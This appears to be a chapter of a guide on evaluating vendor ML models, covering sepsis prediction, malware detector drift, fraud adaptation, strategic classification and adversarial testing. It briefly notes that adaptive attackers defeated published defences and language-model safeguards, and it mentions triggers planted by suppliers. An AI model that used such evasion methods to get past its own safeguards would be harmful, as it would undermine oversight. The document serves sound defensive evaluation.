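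At an alert threshold of 6, the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases (67%), a recall of 33%. It raised alerts for 6,971 patients, or 18% of everyone in the hospital. Only 843 of those patients had sepsis, so precision was about 12%, and staff would have had to examine about eight flagged patients to find one true case. Clinicians were already treating many of the 843. Only 183 had not received timely antibiotics, and these are the patients whose care an alert might have changed.

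Much of the gap between Epic's accuracy claims and Michigan's results may come from how the two sides labeled sepsis rather than from differences between their patients. Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that a member of the research team said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that the two sides defined the onset of sepsis differently. Epic had used billing codes, while Michigan used clinical criteria for infection and organ dysfunction, which the team considered closer to what doctors care about. If the supplier and the buyer label the same patient differently, the model can lose accuracy without any change in patients.

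### Scores that arrive after the doctor

Timing matters even more than the definition. The later a model makes its prediction, the more it can draw on what clinicians have already done. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much this helped the first version of Epic's sepsis model. They used 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan between 2018 and 2020, of which 4.9% involved sepsis. They took the highest score each hospitalisation received before a cut-off, and varied that cut-off.

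| Scores that count | AUROC | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Scores before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Scores before clinicians ordered any test or treatment that suggests sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

With the strictest cut-off, precision was about the same as the share of all hospitalisations with sepsis, so an alert was about as likely to be right as picking a patient at random. The strict cut-off matters because in 85% of the sepsis cases clinicians had ordered something before the patient formally met the criteria. Epic's first version used antibiotics as a predictor, so a patient's score could rise because a doctor already suspected an infection. Kamran and colleagues call this label leakage. It is similar to the problem with the "card replaced" field in the previous section, except that here the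 antibiotic data are available when the model runs, but a score that rises because of them adds nothing to what the doctor already suspects.

Part of the drop may occur simply because early scores are based on fewer test results. Whatever the cause, the range from 0.47 to 0.87 comes from one model and one hospital's patients, and it is wider than the gap between the figures in Epic's fact sheet and the 2021 study. To compare a supplier's figure with its own, a buyer needs to know exactly which predictions went into each.

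Epic disputed the implications. *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that a spokesperson pointed to other organisations that had studied the same model with different workflows and published on its positive effect on patients. Whether the model helps patients is a different question, but a reasonable one. An alert that repeats what a doctor half suspects might still get antibiotics to the patient sooner. Checking this requires comparing patients' outcomes, since AUROC doesn't measure how alerts affect care.

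### The revised version at new hospitals

Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses gradient-boosted trees (many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before it), and hospitals can tune it on data from their own past patients. Epic reported an AUROC between 0.83 and 0.86 at three sites. By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, and more than 100 organisations still used the first version.

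The largest outside test so far covers 227,091 encounters at four US health systems between August 2023 and March 2025. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) set the threshold at each system so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases, then compared the other measures.

| Health system | Base rate | AUROC | Threshold for 60% recall | False-positive rate | Precision |
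|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 17% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 12% | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 6% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 4% | 20% |

This time, three of the four systems matched or beat the lower end of Epic's range, and Michigan was just below it. The new version also did better at every site than the old one, whose AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 on the same patients. So accuracy at a new site can stay close to the supplier's figure, although every site in the study had first tuned the model on its own records.

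The thresholds varied much more than the ranking did. A threshold of 14 caught 60% of cases in Michigan, while Emory needed a threshold of 37 for the same recall. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have caught fewer than 60%. Precision also depended on the base rate. MetroHealth had the best AUROC and the lowest false-positive rate of the four, but its precision was lower than Oregon's because sepsis was much rarer there. At Oregon's base rate, MetroHealth's error rates would have given a precision of about 51%.

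The 60% recall excludes patients who developed sepsis in the first hour of care without a blood count available, because Epic advises against using scores from that hour without one. These patients made up 30% of the sepsis cases in Michigan. Counting them as missed lowers Michigan's recall to about 42%. The model was also live during the study, so its alerts may have prompted doctors to order cultures and antibiotics. Because those orders were part of the definition of sepsis, this would have made the model look better. The rate of sepsis didn't change noticeably after the switch, so the effect was probably small.

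The model did worse at Michigan and Oregon, which are specialist referral centres with sicker patients, more of whom developed sepsis after admission. At Emory and MetroHealth, most cases began in the emergency department. Wong and colleagues think the model is better at recognising sepsis that patients already have when they arrive. This fits earlier work, which found that the first version performed worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions at once, according to University of Michigan IHPI's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. These differences in patient mix are similar to the example of the bank with more large purchases, and a buyer can see them before signing a contract.

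*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested the second version without local tuning. The preprint covers 31,951 hospitalisations at three hospitals near Boston from August to October 2024. The model ran silently, so its scores couldn't influence anyone. With one score per patient, the AUROC was 0.86, which again matched Epic's claim. At the threshold of 25 that Epic recommends for a first evaluation, recall was 62% and precision was 14.5%.

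The researchers then scored the model in a way closer to how nurses encounter it. For each hour of each stay, they took the highest score from the past two hours and checked whether sepsis followed within the next eight. The average AUROC was 0.62 and precision was 4%, or 24 false alerts for every true one. Many hospitals mute alerts for a while after one goes off. When the researchers simulated eight hours of muting, the AUROC fell to 0.53, possibly because an early false alert muted a later true one.

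They argue that using a single score per patient overstates the model's accuracy. For patients with sepsis, the score comes from the eight hours before onset, which nobody can identify in advance, and false alerts earlier in the stay are not counted. For everyone else, it comes from the whole stay, which is usually short, leaving little time for a false alert. The four-system study also scored individual predictions and got between 0.75 and 0.85 over a 12-hour horizon, far above 0.62. Local tuning may explain some of that difference, and so may the averaging. Tuttle and colleagues calculate a separate AUROC for each hour, which gives no advantage to a score that is high only because the patient has just arrived.

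### Testing a model on later data

A buyer can anticipate the change to a new site. Changes over time are harder to see, and the usual way of testing a model hides their effects altogether. *TESSERACT* (Kan, McFadden and colleagues, 2024), which extends a 2019 paper, measured how much this testing hides for detectors of malicious Android apps. It used 259,230 apps from January 2014 to December 2018, about 10% of them malicious. The apps came from AndroZoo, the collection that also supplied the apps for Arp and colleagues' experiment.

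They report results as F1, which combines precision P and recall R into one number:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high. With 90% precision and 50% recall, F1 is 0.64, below their ordinary average of 0.70. F1 depends on the base rate because precision does. The model described at the start of this section has an F1 of 0.90 where 10% of cases are positive and 0.26 where 0.2% are.

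Many researchers had tested such detectors by tenfold cross-validation. They divided all the apps at random into ten parts, trained on nine, tested on the tenth, and repeated this until every part had served as the test. Malicious apps come in families of close relatives, so a random split almost always puts some member of each family in the training data. A detector in use meets families that didn't exist when its developer trained it. Kan and colleagues therefore set three constraints on a fair test:

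- Every training app must be older than every test app.
- Within each test period, such as a month, the harmless and the malicious apps must come from the same dates. Otherwise a detector may learn to tell old apps from new ones, for example by which Android functions they call.
- The share of malicious apps in the test must be close to the share in real use, which they estimate at about 10% for Android in those years.

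They applied these rules to two detectors that use the same features, such as the permissions an app requests. Drebin is a linear model, and DeepDrebin is a neural network. The table gives their F1 scores.

| How the apps were split | Share of malicious apps in training and test | Drebin | DeepDrebin |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random, all years | 90% | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| At random, all years | 10% | 0.85 | 0.84 |
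| Trained on 2014, tested on 2015–2018 | 90% | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Trained on 2014, tested on 2015–2018 | 10% | 0.47 | 0.36 |

Drebin's F1 fell from 0.85 to 0.47 when the apps were split by date. A supplier who broke the third constraint could have hidden most of this drop, because the same split gave 0.80 when 90% of the apps were malicious. But breaking a constraint doesn't always raise a detector's score. Drebin's F1 was only 0.30 when the harmless and malicious apps came from different years.

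The two detectors did equally well in the random test, but Drebin did clearly better on later apps. Researchers had some hope that neural networks would lose accuracy more slowly, partly because of the 2019 paper, but a buyer could not have checked this with the random test.

Ageing probably doesn't explain the whole fall from 0.85 to 0.47. The detectors trained on apps from all five years in the random test but on only one year's apps in the realistic test, and a smaller, narrower training set would hurt performance somewhat even if malware never changed. However, Kan and colleagues left out apps that only one, two or three virus scanners had flagged, which probably made the test easier, so the real figure may be lower than 0.47.

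### Area under time

A single F1 for four years also says nothing about when the decline happened. A detector that works for three years and then fails needs different handling from one that fails in the first month. Kan and colleagues therefore cut the test period into equal slots and calculate the chosen measure, such as F1 or recall, in each. They summarise the resulting curve by the area under time, or AUT. If f(k) is the measure in slot k and there are N slots, then:

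AUT = 1/(N − 1) × the sum, for k from 1 to N − 1, of [f(k) + f(k + 1)] / 2

AUT is calculated by averaging each time slot's score with the next one's, then averaging the results. If a detector's F1 in four successive months is 0.90, 0.80, 0.70 and 0.40, the averages of neighbouring months are 0.85, 0.75 and 0.55. The AUT is their mean, 2.15 / 3, or about 0.72. A detector that was perfect in every month would have an AUT of 1.

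AUT makes it easy to compare two detectors over the same period, but it ignores the order of the monthly values. A detector that stayed at 0.72 every month would have nearly the same AUT as the one above. So would a detector with the same four values in reverse order, although it would be improving. This difference matters to anyone deciding whether to use the detector above in month five. A buyer should ask for the monthly values and use AUT only as a summary of them.

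### Malware detectors that held for nine months

The Android results are on old apps, and later results on Windows malware look much better. *A First Look at System One Decision Models for Malware Detection* (Basciano, Farina and Monteleone, 2026) tested several detectors that were frozen beforehand, including their thresholds. The main detector, S1Mal, uses a type of language model that appeared in September 2026. Given a text description of a file and a fixed question, the model outputs a probability for each permitted answer. S1Mal uses 32 questions about behaviour, such as whether the program writes code into another running program. Decision trees then combine the answers with a score learned from the model's internal representation of the file.

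The researchers trained S1Mal on malware first seen up to October 2019 and tested it on malware from January to September 2020. They set the threshold for a 1% false-positive rate on separate harmless files. Over the nine months, recall was 93.5% and the actual false-positive rate was 1.45%. The AUT of monthly recall was 0.93. Monthly recall trended down by about a quarter of a percentage point a month, too little to distinguish from no trend.

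The language model came out in 2026, so its training data may have included reports on the malware from 2020, which would break the first of Kan and colleagues' constraints. But the study also tested a plain logistic regression on facts about each file, without a language model. Its recall was lower, with an AUT of 0.89, and just as steady, so the stability doesn't seem to depend on the language model having been trained on those reports. The harmless files had no reliable dates, so nobody knows whether the false-positive rate rose during the nine months.

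The same frozen detectors did far worse on a second collection of Windows malware, SOREL-20M. S1Mal's recall fell to 54.8%. The plain logistic regression's recall fell less, from 88.2% to 66.5%, and ended up higher than S1Mal's.

Ageing can't explain this drop, because the SOREL-20M files in the study date from January to May 2017, more than two years before the malware that the detectors trained on. The files also came from a different source, which may have collected different families of malware in different proportions. The study has no collection that changes only the source or only the period, so it can't show how much each contributed. It does show that nine months of stable performance within one collection didn't predict performance on another. For a buyer, this is the same problem as in the Epic case, except that the new site is a security company's own feed of files rather than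 a hospital.

Basciano and colleagues point out that S1Mal still ranked the files well, with an AUROC of 0.945 for the 2017 malware against the original harmless files, compared with 0.995 in the main test. They conclude that the ranking carries over and that a new feed needs its own threshold. That is only partly reassuring, because they had set the threshold using harmless files alone, and the harmless files in this comparison were the same as before. Lowering the threshold to catch more of the 2017 malware would therefore have flagged more harmless files too. A new threshold would recover the lost recall without flagging more harmless files only if the new feed's harmless files also scored lower.

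Another of their experiments is an example of this. They took a detector built on the same language model, stored its weights at lower precision so that it would fit on a laptop, and kept the same threshold. On the same files, recall fell from 90.3% to 52.2%, while the AUROC hardly moved (0.992 to 0.983). The false-positive rate also fell, from 1.9% to 0.2%. All the scores had shifted downwards, so here a lower threshold would recover much of the loss. A buyer who sees recall drop should check the false-positive rate before deciding what has gone wrong. Buyers should also ask whether the supplier tested the version they will install.

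### How fast models age

These results vary too much to give a buyer a single rate of decay to apply to its own model. Drebin's F1 over four years was about half of what random testing suggested, while Windows detectors barely changed in nine months. The different time spans explain some of this gap, as do the different measures, because F1 also reflects false alarms and the nine-month trend covers only recall. Drift also varies by field, and Kan and colleagues found it less pronounced in Windows programs and PDF files than on Android. A detector trained on the EMBER2024 collection, which the next section covers, still caught 94.5% of malicious files at a 1% false-positive rate in the twelve weeks after its training data ended.

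Outside security, Epic's first sepsis model offers a rough check. When the four health systems switched to the second version, they left the first one running in the background. Epic had released it in 2018, so by then it was between five and seven years old, and its AUROC was still at least 0.65 at every site. In Michigan it had been 0.63 in 2018 and 2019. The two studies define sepsis differently and exclude different patients, so a modest decline could be hiding in the comparison, but a collapse like Drebin's would be hard to miss. Patients don't rewrite themselves every few months as malware does. (A model that starts at 0.63 also hasn't much left to lose.)

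The sepsis model missed cases and raised false alerts from the start in Michigan. Moving to a new site reduced its accuracy more than years of ageing did. Fraud probably changes more like malware does, because the people behind it have reasons to change their methods, so a bank shouldn't use a hospital's timetable.

### What a test on later data supports

A time-ordered test estimates how quickly a model's accuracy would have fallen over a particular past period. If the supplier trains on payments up to the end of 2024 and tests on each month of 2025, the monthly figures show how accurate the model would have been in 2025 at a bank whose payments resembled the supplier's. A bank that uses these figures to predict accuracy in 2027 is assuming that fraud will change about as fast as it did in 2025.

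The bank can partly test that assumption by asking the supplier to repeat the exercise from several starting dates. Suppose the supplier does this for four years, and recall after twelve months is down by 3, 4, 5 and 12 points. The bank then knows that a 5-point loss is ordinary and that a 12-point loss has happened once, so it can plan for a loss that large and decide how often the supplier should retrain. It should also ask for the results at the threshold the supplier set at each starting date, because the sepsis and malware results suggest that a model's ranking can still look good long after its threshold has stopped working.

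But four years are only four observations, however many million payments each contains. Having many payments makes each year's figure precise, but it gives very little information about how different the next year could be. Turning the 12 points into a maximum would also require limits on how far the inputs and the right answers can change in a year. Those limits are the last two terms of Ben-David's inequality, and past data can't supply either for a future year. A model tested on British card fraud up to 2005 might have shown a gentle decline every year, with no sign of the change that Chip and PIN would bring in 2006.

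## How adversaries adapt, and how to test for it

When a bank installs a fraud model, fraudsters react much as they did to Chip and PIN, but on a smaller scale. Some of those it blocks give up, some try another bank, and some keep changing their payments until one goes through. From then on, a growing share of the frauds that reach the model come from people who know something about what it misses. The supplier's tests, even time-ordered ones, use frauds from before this reaction.

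To predict the reaction, the bank needs to know what fraudsters want, what they can change, and how much money or effort each change takes. Researchers have studied these questions as a game between two players.

### The adaptation game

*Adversarial Classification* (2004), by Nilesh Dalvi and colleagues, sets out an early model of how adversaries adapt, with spam filters as its main example. The spammer looks for the cheapest changes that get a message past the filter, and makes them only if delivery is worth more than they cost. The owner then redesigns the filter, assuming that spammers will do this.

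Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, wanted a game that also covers people with honest reasons to look good, such as applicants to a school. Their players are Jury, who classifies, and Contestant, whom Jury classifies. It goes like this:

1. Jury publishes a classifier f, which accepts an input (f = 1) or rejects it (f = −1).
2. Contestant starts with a true input x and may change it to y, at a cost c(x, y).
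3. Contestant receives f(y) − c(x, y). Jury succeeds if f(y) is the correct answer for the original x.

Contestant gains 2 by going from rejection to acceptance (from −1 to 1), so it changes x only if the cost of reaching some accepted input is less than 2. The correct answer still depends on the original x after the change, because disguising a fraud doesn't make it legitimate.

In their opening example, a school counts the books in applicants' homes because children from homes with many books tend to do better at school. Parents might then buy books nobody reads. Suppose the school wants children from homes with more than 100 books, and that buying 50 books costs a family as much as a place is worth. If the school asks for 101 books, any family with at least 52 can profitably buy the rest. If it asks for 150, a family with 101 will buy the missing 49, while a family with 100 would have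 to buy 50 and gain nothing. The school therefore gets exactly the pupils it wants by deliberately setting the threshold too high, but families buy a lot of useless books to meet it.

A stricter fraud threshold would also stop more of a bank's genuine customers, because they don't adjust their shopping to suit the model.

Hardt and colleagues prove that Jury can get arbitrarily close to the best possible result in reasonable computing time if the cost has the form c(x, y) = max{0, c₂(y) − c₁(x)}. The book example fits this form because the cost is the price of the extra books. For costs in general, even approximating the best result is NP-hard, so nobody knows an efficient method and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Hardt and colleagues also tested their method on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. It beat a standard classifier even when they had misjudged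 the spammers' costs and only a little gaming took place. But they calculated the spammers' reactions from a cost function they wrote themselves, so the experiment doesn't show what real spammers would have done.

In this game Contestant knows the classifier, but suppliers keep fraud models secret. Hardt and colleagues don't think secrecy is a robust solution, because details leak and outsiders can often learn about a classifier from its decisions. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) studies the case in which Jury doesn't publish f and Contestant has to estimate it from whatever data she can get. A fraudster who knows which of last month's stolen cards worked is in this position. Secrecy makes evasion harder, and a test can measure how much harder.

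### What evasion costs

Suppose a detector catches 95 of every 100 frauds before anyone reacts to it. Each fraudster it catches would gain €80 by evading it, and their costs of evading are spread evenly from €0 to €200. The 40% whose cost is below €80 profit from evading, so 38 of the 95 frauds now get through and recall falls to 57%.

In general, if r is the recall before anyone reacts, g is the gain from evading and C is the highest cost, with g no larger than C:

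recall after adaptation = r × (1 − g/C)

The table applies this to three detectors, with a gain of €80 throughout.

| Evasion costs run from €0 to | Share who evade | Recall was 90% | Recall was 95% | Recall was 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €100 | 80% | 18% | 19% | 20% |
| €200 | 40% | 54% | 57% | 59% |
| €400 | 20% | 72% | 76% | 79% |
| €800 | 10% | 81% | 86% | 89% |

Suppliers compete on initial recall, but in this table it affects final recall less than the cost of evasion does. Starting from the €200 row, doubling the cost of evasion raises final recall by about 19 points, while replacing a 90% detector with a 99% one adds 5. If evasion costs up to €200, even a detector that initially caught 100% would end at 60%. A detector that initially caught only 76% would end slightly higher if evasion cost up to €400.

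Initial accuracy matters more when few people would gain from evading the model. If evasion costs ranged up to €8,000, only 1% of fraudsters would evade, and the 99% detector would still outperform the 90% one by about nine points. A hospital buying a sepsis score is in a similar position, since patients gain nothing by hiding an infection.

The example also assumes that fraudsters pay the full cost for each fraud. In practice, much of the cost may be paid once, to find a method that then works many times. Suppose a method costs €2,000 to find and each bank closes the gap after ten fraudulent payments. The method earns €800 if one bank uses the model, which doesn't cover the cost of finding it, but €40,000 if 50 banks do. More people are therefore likely to work on beating a widely sold model. A bank can ask how many other customers run the same version, and whether a method that works at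 one of them would work at all of them.

### Performative risk

In 2020 Juan Perdomo and colleagues placed strategic classification within a broader framework, performative prediction, which covers any model whose predictions change the data it later receives. This can happen without an adversary, as when a sepsis alert prompts a doctor to order antibiotics, which changes the patient's record. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) observe in *Performative Prediction* that these effects often appear in machine learning as distribution shift.

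Let θ stand for a model, including its threshold. Let Z be a labelled case and ℓ(Z; θ) the loss on it, for instance 1 if the model gets the case wrong and 0 if it gets it right. Let D(θ) be the distribution of cases that arise once θ is in use. In the notation of *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024), which looks for drift that a model's own predictions have caused, the performative risk is:

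Risk(θ, D) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ)

A held-out test estimates something else:

E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ₀)

Here θ₀ is whatever model or set of rules was in place when the supplier collected its data. A larger test set gives a more precise estimate of the second quantity but doesn't show how far it is from the first.

The difference can reverse a choice between two models. Let model A be the 95% detector above, with evasion costs of up to €200. Let model B catch 80% at first, with evasion costs of up to €800, because it relies on things that fraudsters find hard to change. Assume also that disguising a payment from one model doesn't hide it from the other. Recall then depends on which model was running when the bank collected the test payments:

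| Model in use when the payments were made | A's recall | B's recall |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 95% | 80% |
| A | 57% | 80% |
| B | 95% | 72% |

The supplier's test corresponds to the top row, where A leads by 15 points. Once installed, A catches 57% of frauds and B catches 72%, so B has the lower performative risk if we count only missed frauds.

Suppose the bank installs B and, a year later, tests A on its recent payments. A looks 23 points better because fraudsters have had no reason to evade it. If the bank switches, A's recall drops to 57%, and B soon looks better again. Any model that fraudsters haven't yet adapted to has this advantage over the one in use, so a bank should discount a new model's lead on recent payments.

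Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively stable if it is the best model for the data its own use produces, and performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk of any model. In this example, B is optimal and neither model is stable. Repeated risk minimisation, their term for repeatedly retraining on the newest data, leads to a stable model if it settles down, but that model may be worse than the optimal one. In the example, it would switch between A and B forever. Suppliers often advertise frequent retraining, which helps if they change the model faster than fraudsters can adapt. The formula leaves out this benefit because D(θ) describes the data after everyone has reacted, not how long they take to react.

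### What attackers do in practice

The theory needs a cost of evasion, and the public evidence on real attackers mostly describes their methods without pricing them.

Malware is the clearest case of people checking their work against commercial detectors. VirusTotal is a website that scans any submitted file with about 70 antivirus products. *Trident* (Saul, Chia and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research reporting that malware developers often submit early versions to public tools of this kind and revise them until they go undetected. Attackers can therefore check a new file against any supplier's product that runs on such a site, at almost no cost, before they release it.

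How hard a detector is to evade also depends on what it examines. Many malware detectors examine a file without running it, and Saul and colleagues point out that malware writers can change the features these detectors use without changing what the program does. Changing the program's behaviour is harder, because the behaviour is what does the damage. Saul and colleagues had a language model, Gemini 3, write detection rules from records of how malware behaved in an isolated test environment, then combined these rules with an ordinary classifier and Gemini's own assessment of the records. Over the year after the training month, the ordinary classifier's F1 fell from 0.975 to 0.91, while the combined system's stayed at 0.975.

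This supports the idea that behaviour changes more slowly, but it tests drift rather than adaptation by adversaries, because the malware dates from 2019 and 2020 and its authors were not trying to evade a system that appeared in 2026. Gemini 3 may also have learned about some of that malware in training.

In payment fraud, the documented adaptations are less technical. For example, fraudsters have shifted towards tricking customers into sending the money themselves. The real account holder makes these payments, so a card-fraud model could keep its 90% recall on stolen cards while the losses moved to payments it never scores. The published records describe reactions to the defences of a whole country or industry, so a bank can't use them to work out how hard it is to evade one particular model.

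Academic work on attacking models has concentrated on attackers who have the model's weights. They can calculate its gradient, which shows how the score responds to small changes in each input, and use it to search efficiently for an input that the model gets wrong. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) argues that attackers outside the laboratory mostly guess and use simple tactics. It also quotes the head of AI at Sophos, a security company, who said that building a tool to produce many varied attacks costs more than calculating the gradient.

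Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public list of harms involving AI, and found no real incident that involved gradients. They also obtained data from a security company's working detector for phishing pages (fake websites that collect passwords). In July 2022 the detector gave uncertain results for about 9,000 phishing pages. Most of these were unlike anything in its training data, and the pages in a small sample of the rest used tricks known for decades.

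The lack of recorded cases is only weak evidence that none occurred, because a successful evasion that nobody noticed wouldn't be in any database. Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that they can't prove the claim yet. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on detecting intrusions into computer networks, still reports no concrete evidence of such an attack, but it relies on Apruzzese and colleagues rather than a new search.

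Real attackers also have to defeat more than a model. Facebook's spam defences, another of the case studies, have several layers that combine machine learning with other rules. The first layers block large-scale attacks, including attempts to learn about the system by sending it many posts. Spammers have to get past every layer, and they may not learn quickly which one stopped them. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, likewise note that researchers often study models in isolation, although in practice models are part of larger systems.

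Researchers rarely report how much money or effort attacks and defences require. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed all 88 papers on attacking or defending models that appeared at the four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Only three gave a cost in money, and none counted human effort. A 2021 contest, in which entrants had to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible, shows why these omissions matter. The winning team used 320 queries but was the last to submit its solution, while the third-place team used 608 and was the first. Both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. An attacker in a hurry might prefer the third-place team's approach, even though it needed more queries.

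### Malware that nobody caught at first

Buyers can learn from attacks that have already beaten other detectors. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) presents a collection of 3,238,315 files in six formats, including Windows programs, Android apps and PDFs, that people first submitted to VirusTotal between September 2023 and December 2024. It labels a file harmless if no antivirus product flagged it in a scan at least 30 days after it first appeared, and malicious if five or more unrelated products did. It leaves out files in between, which probably makes every test on the collection somewhat easier.

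They trained a classifier of gradient-boosted trees on the first 52 weeks, with 2,626,000 files, and ran three tests:

- The ordinary test used the next 12 weeks, with 303,000 malicious and 303,000 harmless files.
- The new-family test used 2,709 malicious files from those 12 weeks. They belonged to 75 malware families that appeared at least ten times in the test weeks and never in the training data.
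- The challenge test used 6,315 malicious files that none of the products on VirusTotal caught at first.

All three used the same 303,000 harmless files.

| Test | Malicious files | Share of all files in the test | PR AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 303,000 | 50% | 0.997 |
| New families | 2,709 | 0.9% | 0.899 |
| Challenge | 6,315 | 2.0% | 0.572 |

PR AUC is the area under the precision-recall curve. The curve plots precision against recall as the classifier's threshold is lowered from a level so high that it flags almost nothing. The area is the average precision over all levels of recall, and a perfect classifier scores 1.

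PR AUC depends on the base rate because precision does. A classifier that scored files at random would get about 0.5 on the ordinary test, 0.009 on the new families and 0.02 on the challenge files. The three results in the table are therefore not directly comparable.

Joyce and colleagues conclude that performance clearly degrades on new families, but the class balance could explain much of the fall from 0.997 to 0.899. A detector with 90% recall on both old and new families and a 0.1% false-positive rate would flag 303 harmless files in either test. Its precision would still be 99.9% on the ordinary test and 89% on the new-family test, because the new-family test has fewer malicious files. A fair comparison would draw 2,709 malicious files at random from the familiar families, test them with the same harmless files, and compare that score with 0.899.

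The challenge result is firmer. Its share of malicious files is more than twice that of the new-family test, which should have raised the score, yet the score is far lower. AUROC, which doesn't depend on class balance, also fell, from 0.997 on the ordinary test to 0.954. This means the classifier ranked a malicious file below a harmless one in about 0.3% of pairs on the ordinary test and 4.6% on the challenge test, some 15 times as often. Joyce and colleagues prefer PR AUC here because AUROC can be high even when most alerts would be false. AUROC is therefore a poor guide to whether a detector is usable, but it suits a comparison between two sets of malware.

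The Android results suggest that a buyer who relies on an ordinary test can also pick the wrong detector. A classifier that Joyce and colleagues trained only on Android apps beat the general one on the ordinary Android test, with a PR AUC of 0.988 against 0.974. On the 256 Android apps in the challenge set, its PR AUC was 0.237, against 0.764 for the general one. The sample is small, though, and the specialised classifier had the higher AUROC on both tests. Presumably the general classifier gave more of the evasive apps very high scores but also more of them very low ones.

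The challenge test gives limited evidence about an adaptive adversary, for two reasons. First, its files come from all 64 weeks, so many are no newer than the training data. Some may also have close relatives in the training data, because Joyce and colleagues removed near-duplicates only within the same week. Second, the files had evaded other companies' products, but nobody had yet tried to evade this classifier, so its recall against people who tried could be lower still.

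The ordinary test would not have revealed any of this. It excluded the challenge files, and new families made up under 1% of its malicious files, so a classifier that missed every file from a new family would have lost only 0.9 percentage points of recall.

### Tests on withheld families

A supplier can simulate new kinds of fraud by withholding known kinds from training. It groups past frauds by method or gang. For each group in turn, it removes every case in that group from the training data, retrains the model, and measures recall on the removed cases at a threshold it fixed beforehand.

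The bank should ask for each group's recall as well as the average. If a model catches 90% of withheld frauds on average but only 10% in three groups out of 20, it will sometimes miss most of the frauds that use a new method. The number of groups matters more than the number of frauds, for the same reason that four years of payments gave only four observations of drift. A bank without the training data can't withhold groups from training, but it can test a frozen model on methods that first appeared after the supplier froze it. Buyers of deepfake detectors can do the same with images from new generators.

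Withheld groups are easier than truly new ones in one respect, because the supplier's engineers knew about the old frauds when they chose the model's inputs. Removing the cases from the training data doesn't remove the effect of that knowledge.

How quickly the model recovers is also worth measuring. *FARM* (Guldemir, Olukoya and Martínez-del-Rincón, 2026) describes a system that identifies the family of a piece of Windows malware. With a few labelled examples of each new family, it reached an average F1 of 0.85 on families it had not seen in training, and full retraining raised this to 0.94. Naming a family is a different task from detecting malware, so these scores don't carry over to detection. But the bank could ask a fraud supplier for the same kind of test, in which the supplier adds 10 or 50 frauds from a withheld group back to the training data and measures recall on the rest of the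 group. If the model needs 50 examples to learn a new method, the bank will have to identify about 50 such frauds before retraining helps.

### Letting the testers respond

Testing a model against a collection of old attacks shows only whether it resists those attacks. A supplier can block each one without making the model any harder to beat in other ways. The best-known demonstration is *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), in which Florian Tramèr and colleagues examined 13 published defences for machine-learning models and got past all of them by studying how each worked and designing an attack for it. The defences' developers had already tested them, often with attacks meant to adapt to the defence. In later tests of safeguards on language models, many defences likewise held against a fixed list of attacks but failed against testers who could adapt their attacks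 to the defence.

The test must therefore let people react to the model the bank wants to buy. Before testing starts, the bank should write down the testers' goal, what they know, how often they may query the model, and how it will measure the resources they use. Security researchers call this a threat model. Apruzzese and colleagues describe its usual elements as the attacker's goal, knowledge, capabilities and strategy, and argue that these should refer to the whole system, not just the model inside it.

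The testers' goal should be what a criminal wants. "Make the model misclassify a payment" is too easy, since a tester could meet it by shrinking a €500 fraud to €1. "Get €500 out of a test account within a day" rules that out and also lets testers bypass the model, as real fraudsters do.

For knowledge, it makes sense to run the test at more than one level. Testers might first know only what any cardholder knows, and later also see the supplier's documentation and the model's scores. Many researchers hold that tests should assume the worst case, because an attacker may one day learn everything. Apruzzese and colleagues reply that defences which stop only poorly informed attackers still have value, since those attackers are more common. Two results, one for each kind, let the bank see how much it depends on secrecy. (Neither will reveal a trigger that the supplier itself has planted in the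 model, except by luck.)

The query budget should match the number of queries a real attacker could make. Each attempt with a stolen card risks losing the card, so a few dozen attempts may be realistic for one person and a few thousand for a gang. If anyone can buy the software and run it at home, there may be no practical limit on queries. The cost should include the testers' hours, as the phishing contest shows.

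The result is a curve of recall against effort. Suppose testers try to get 100 frauds past each of two frozen models, working up to 16 hours on each fraud, and the bank counts how many frauds the model still catches:

| Hours of work per fraud | Model A still catches | Model B still catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95 | 84 |
| 1 | 71 | 82 |
| 4 | 48 | 75 |
| 16 | 30 | 61 |

A conventional test would show only the top row, which favours A. If a fraudster's time is worth €20 an hour, a gain of €80 pays for four hours of work. Against that much effort, B catches 75 frauds and A catches 48. If the method will work on ten payments, the gain is €800, which pays for 40 hours, more than the testers spent. The bank then knows only that B's recall would probably be 61% or less.

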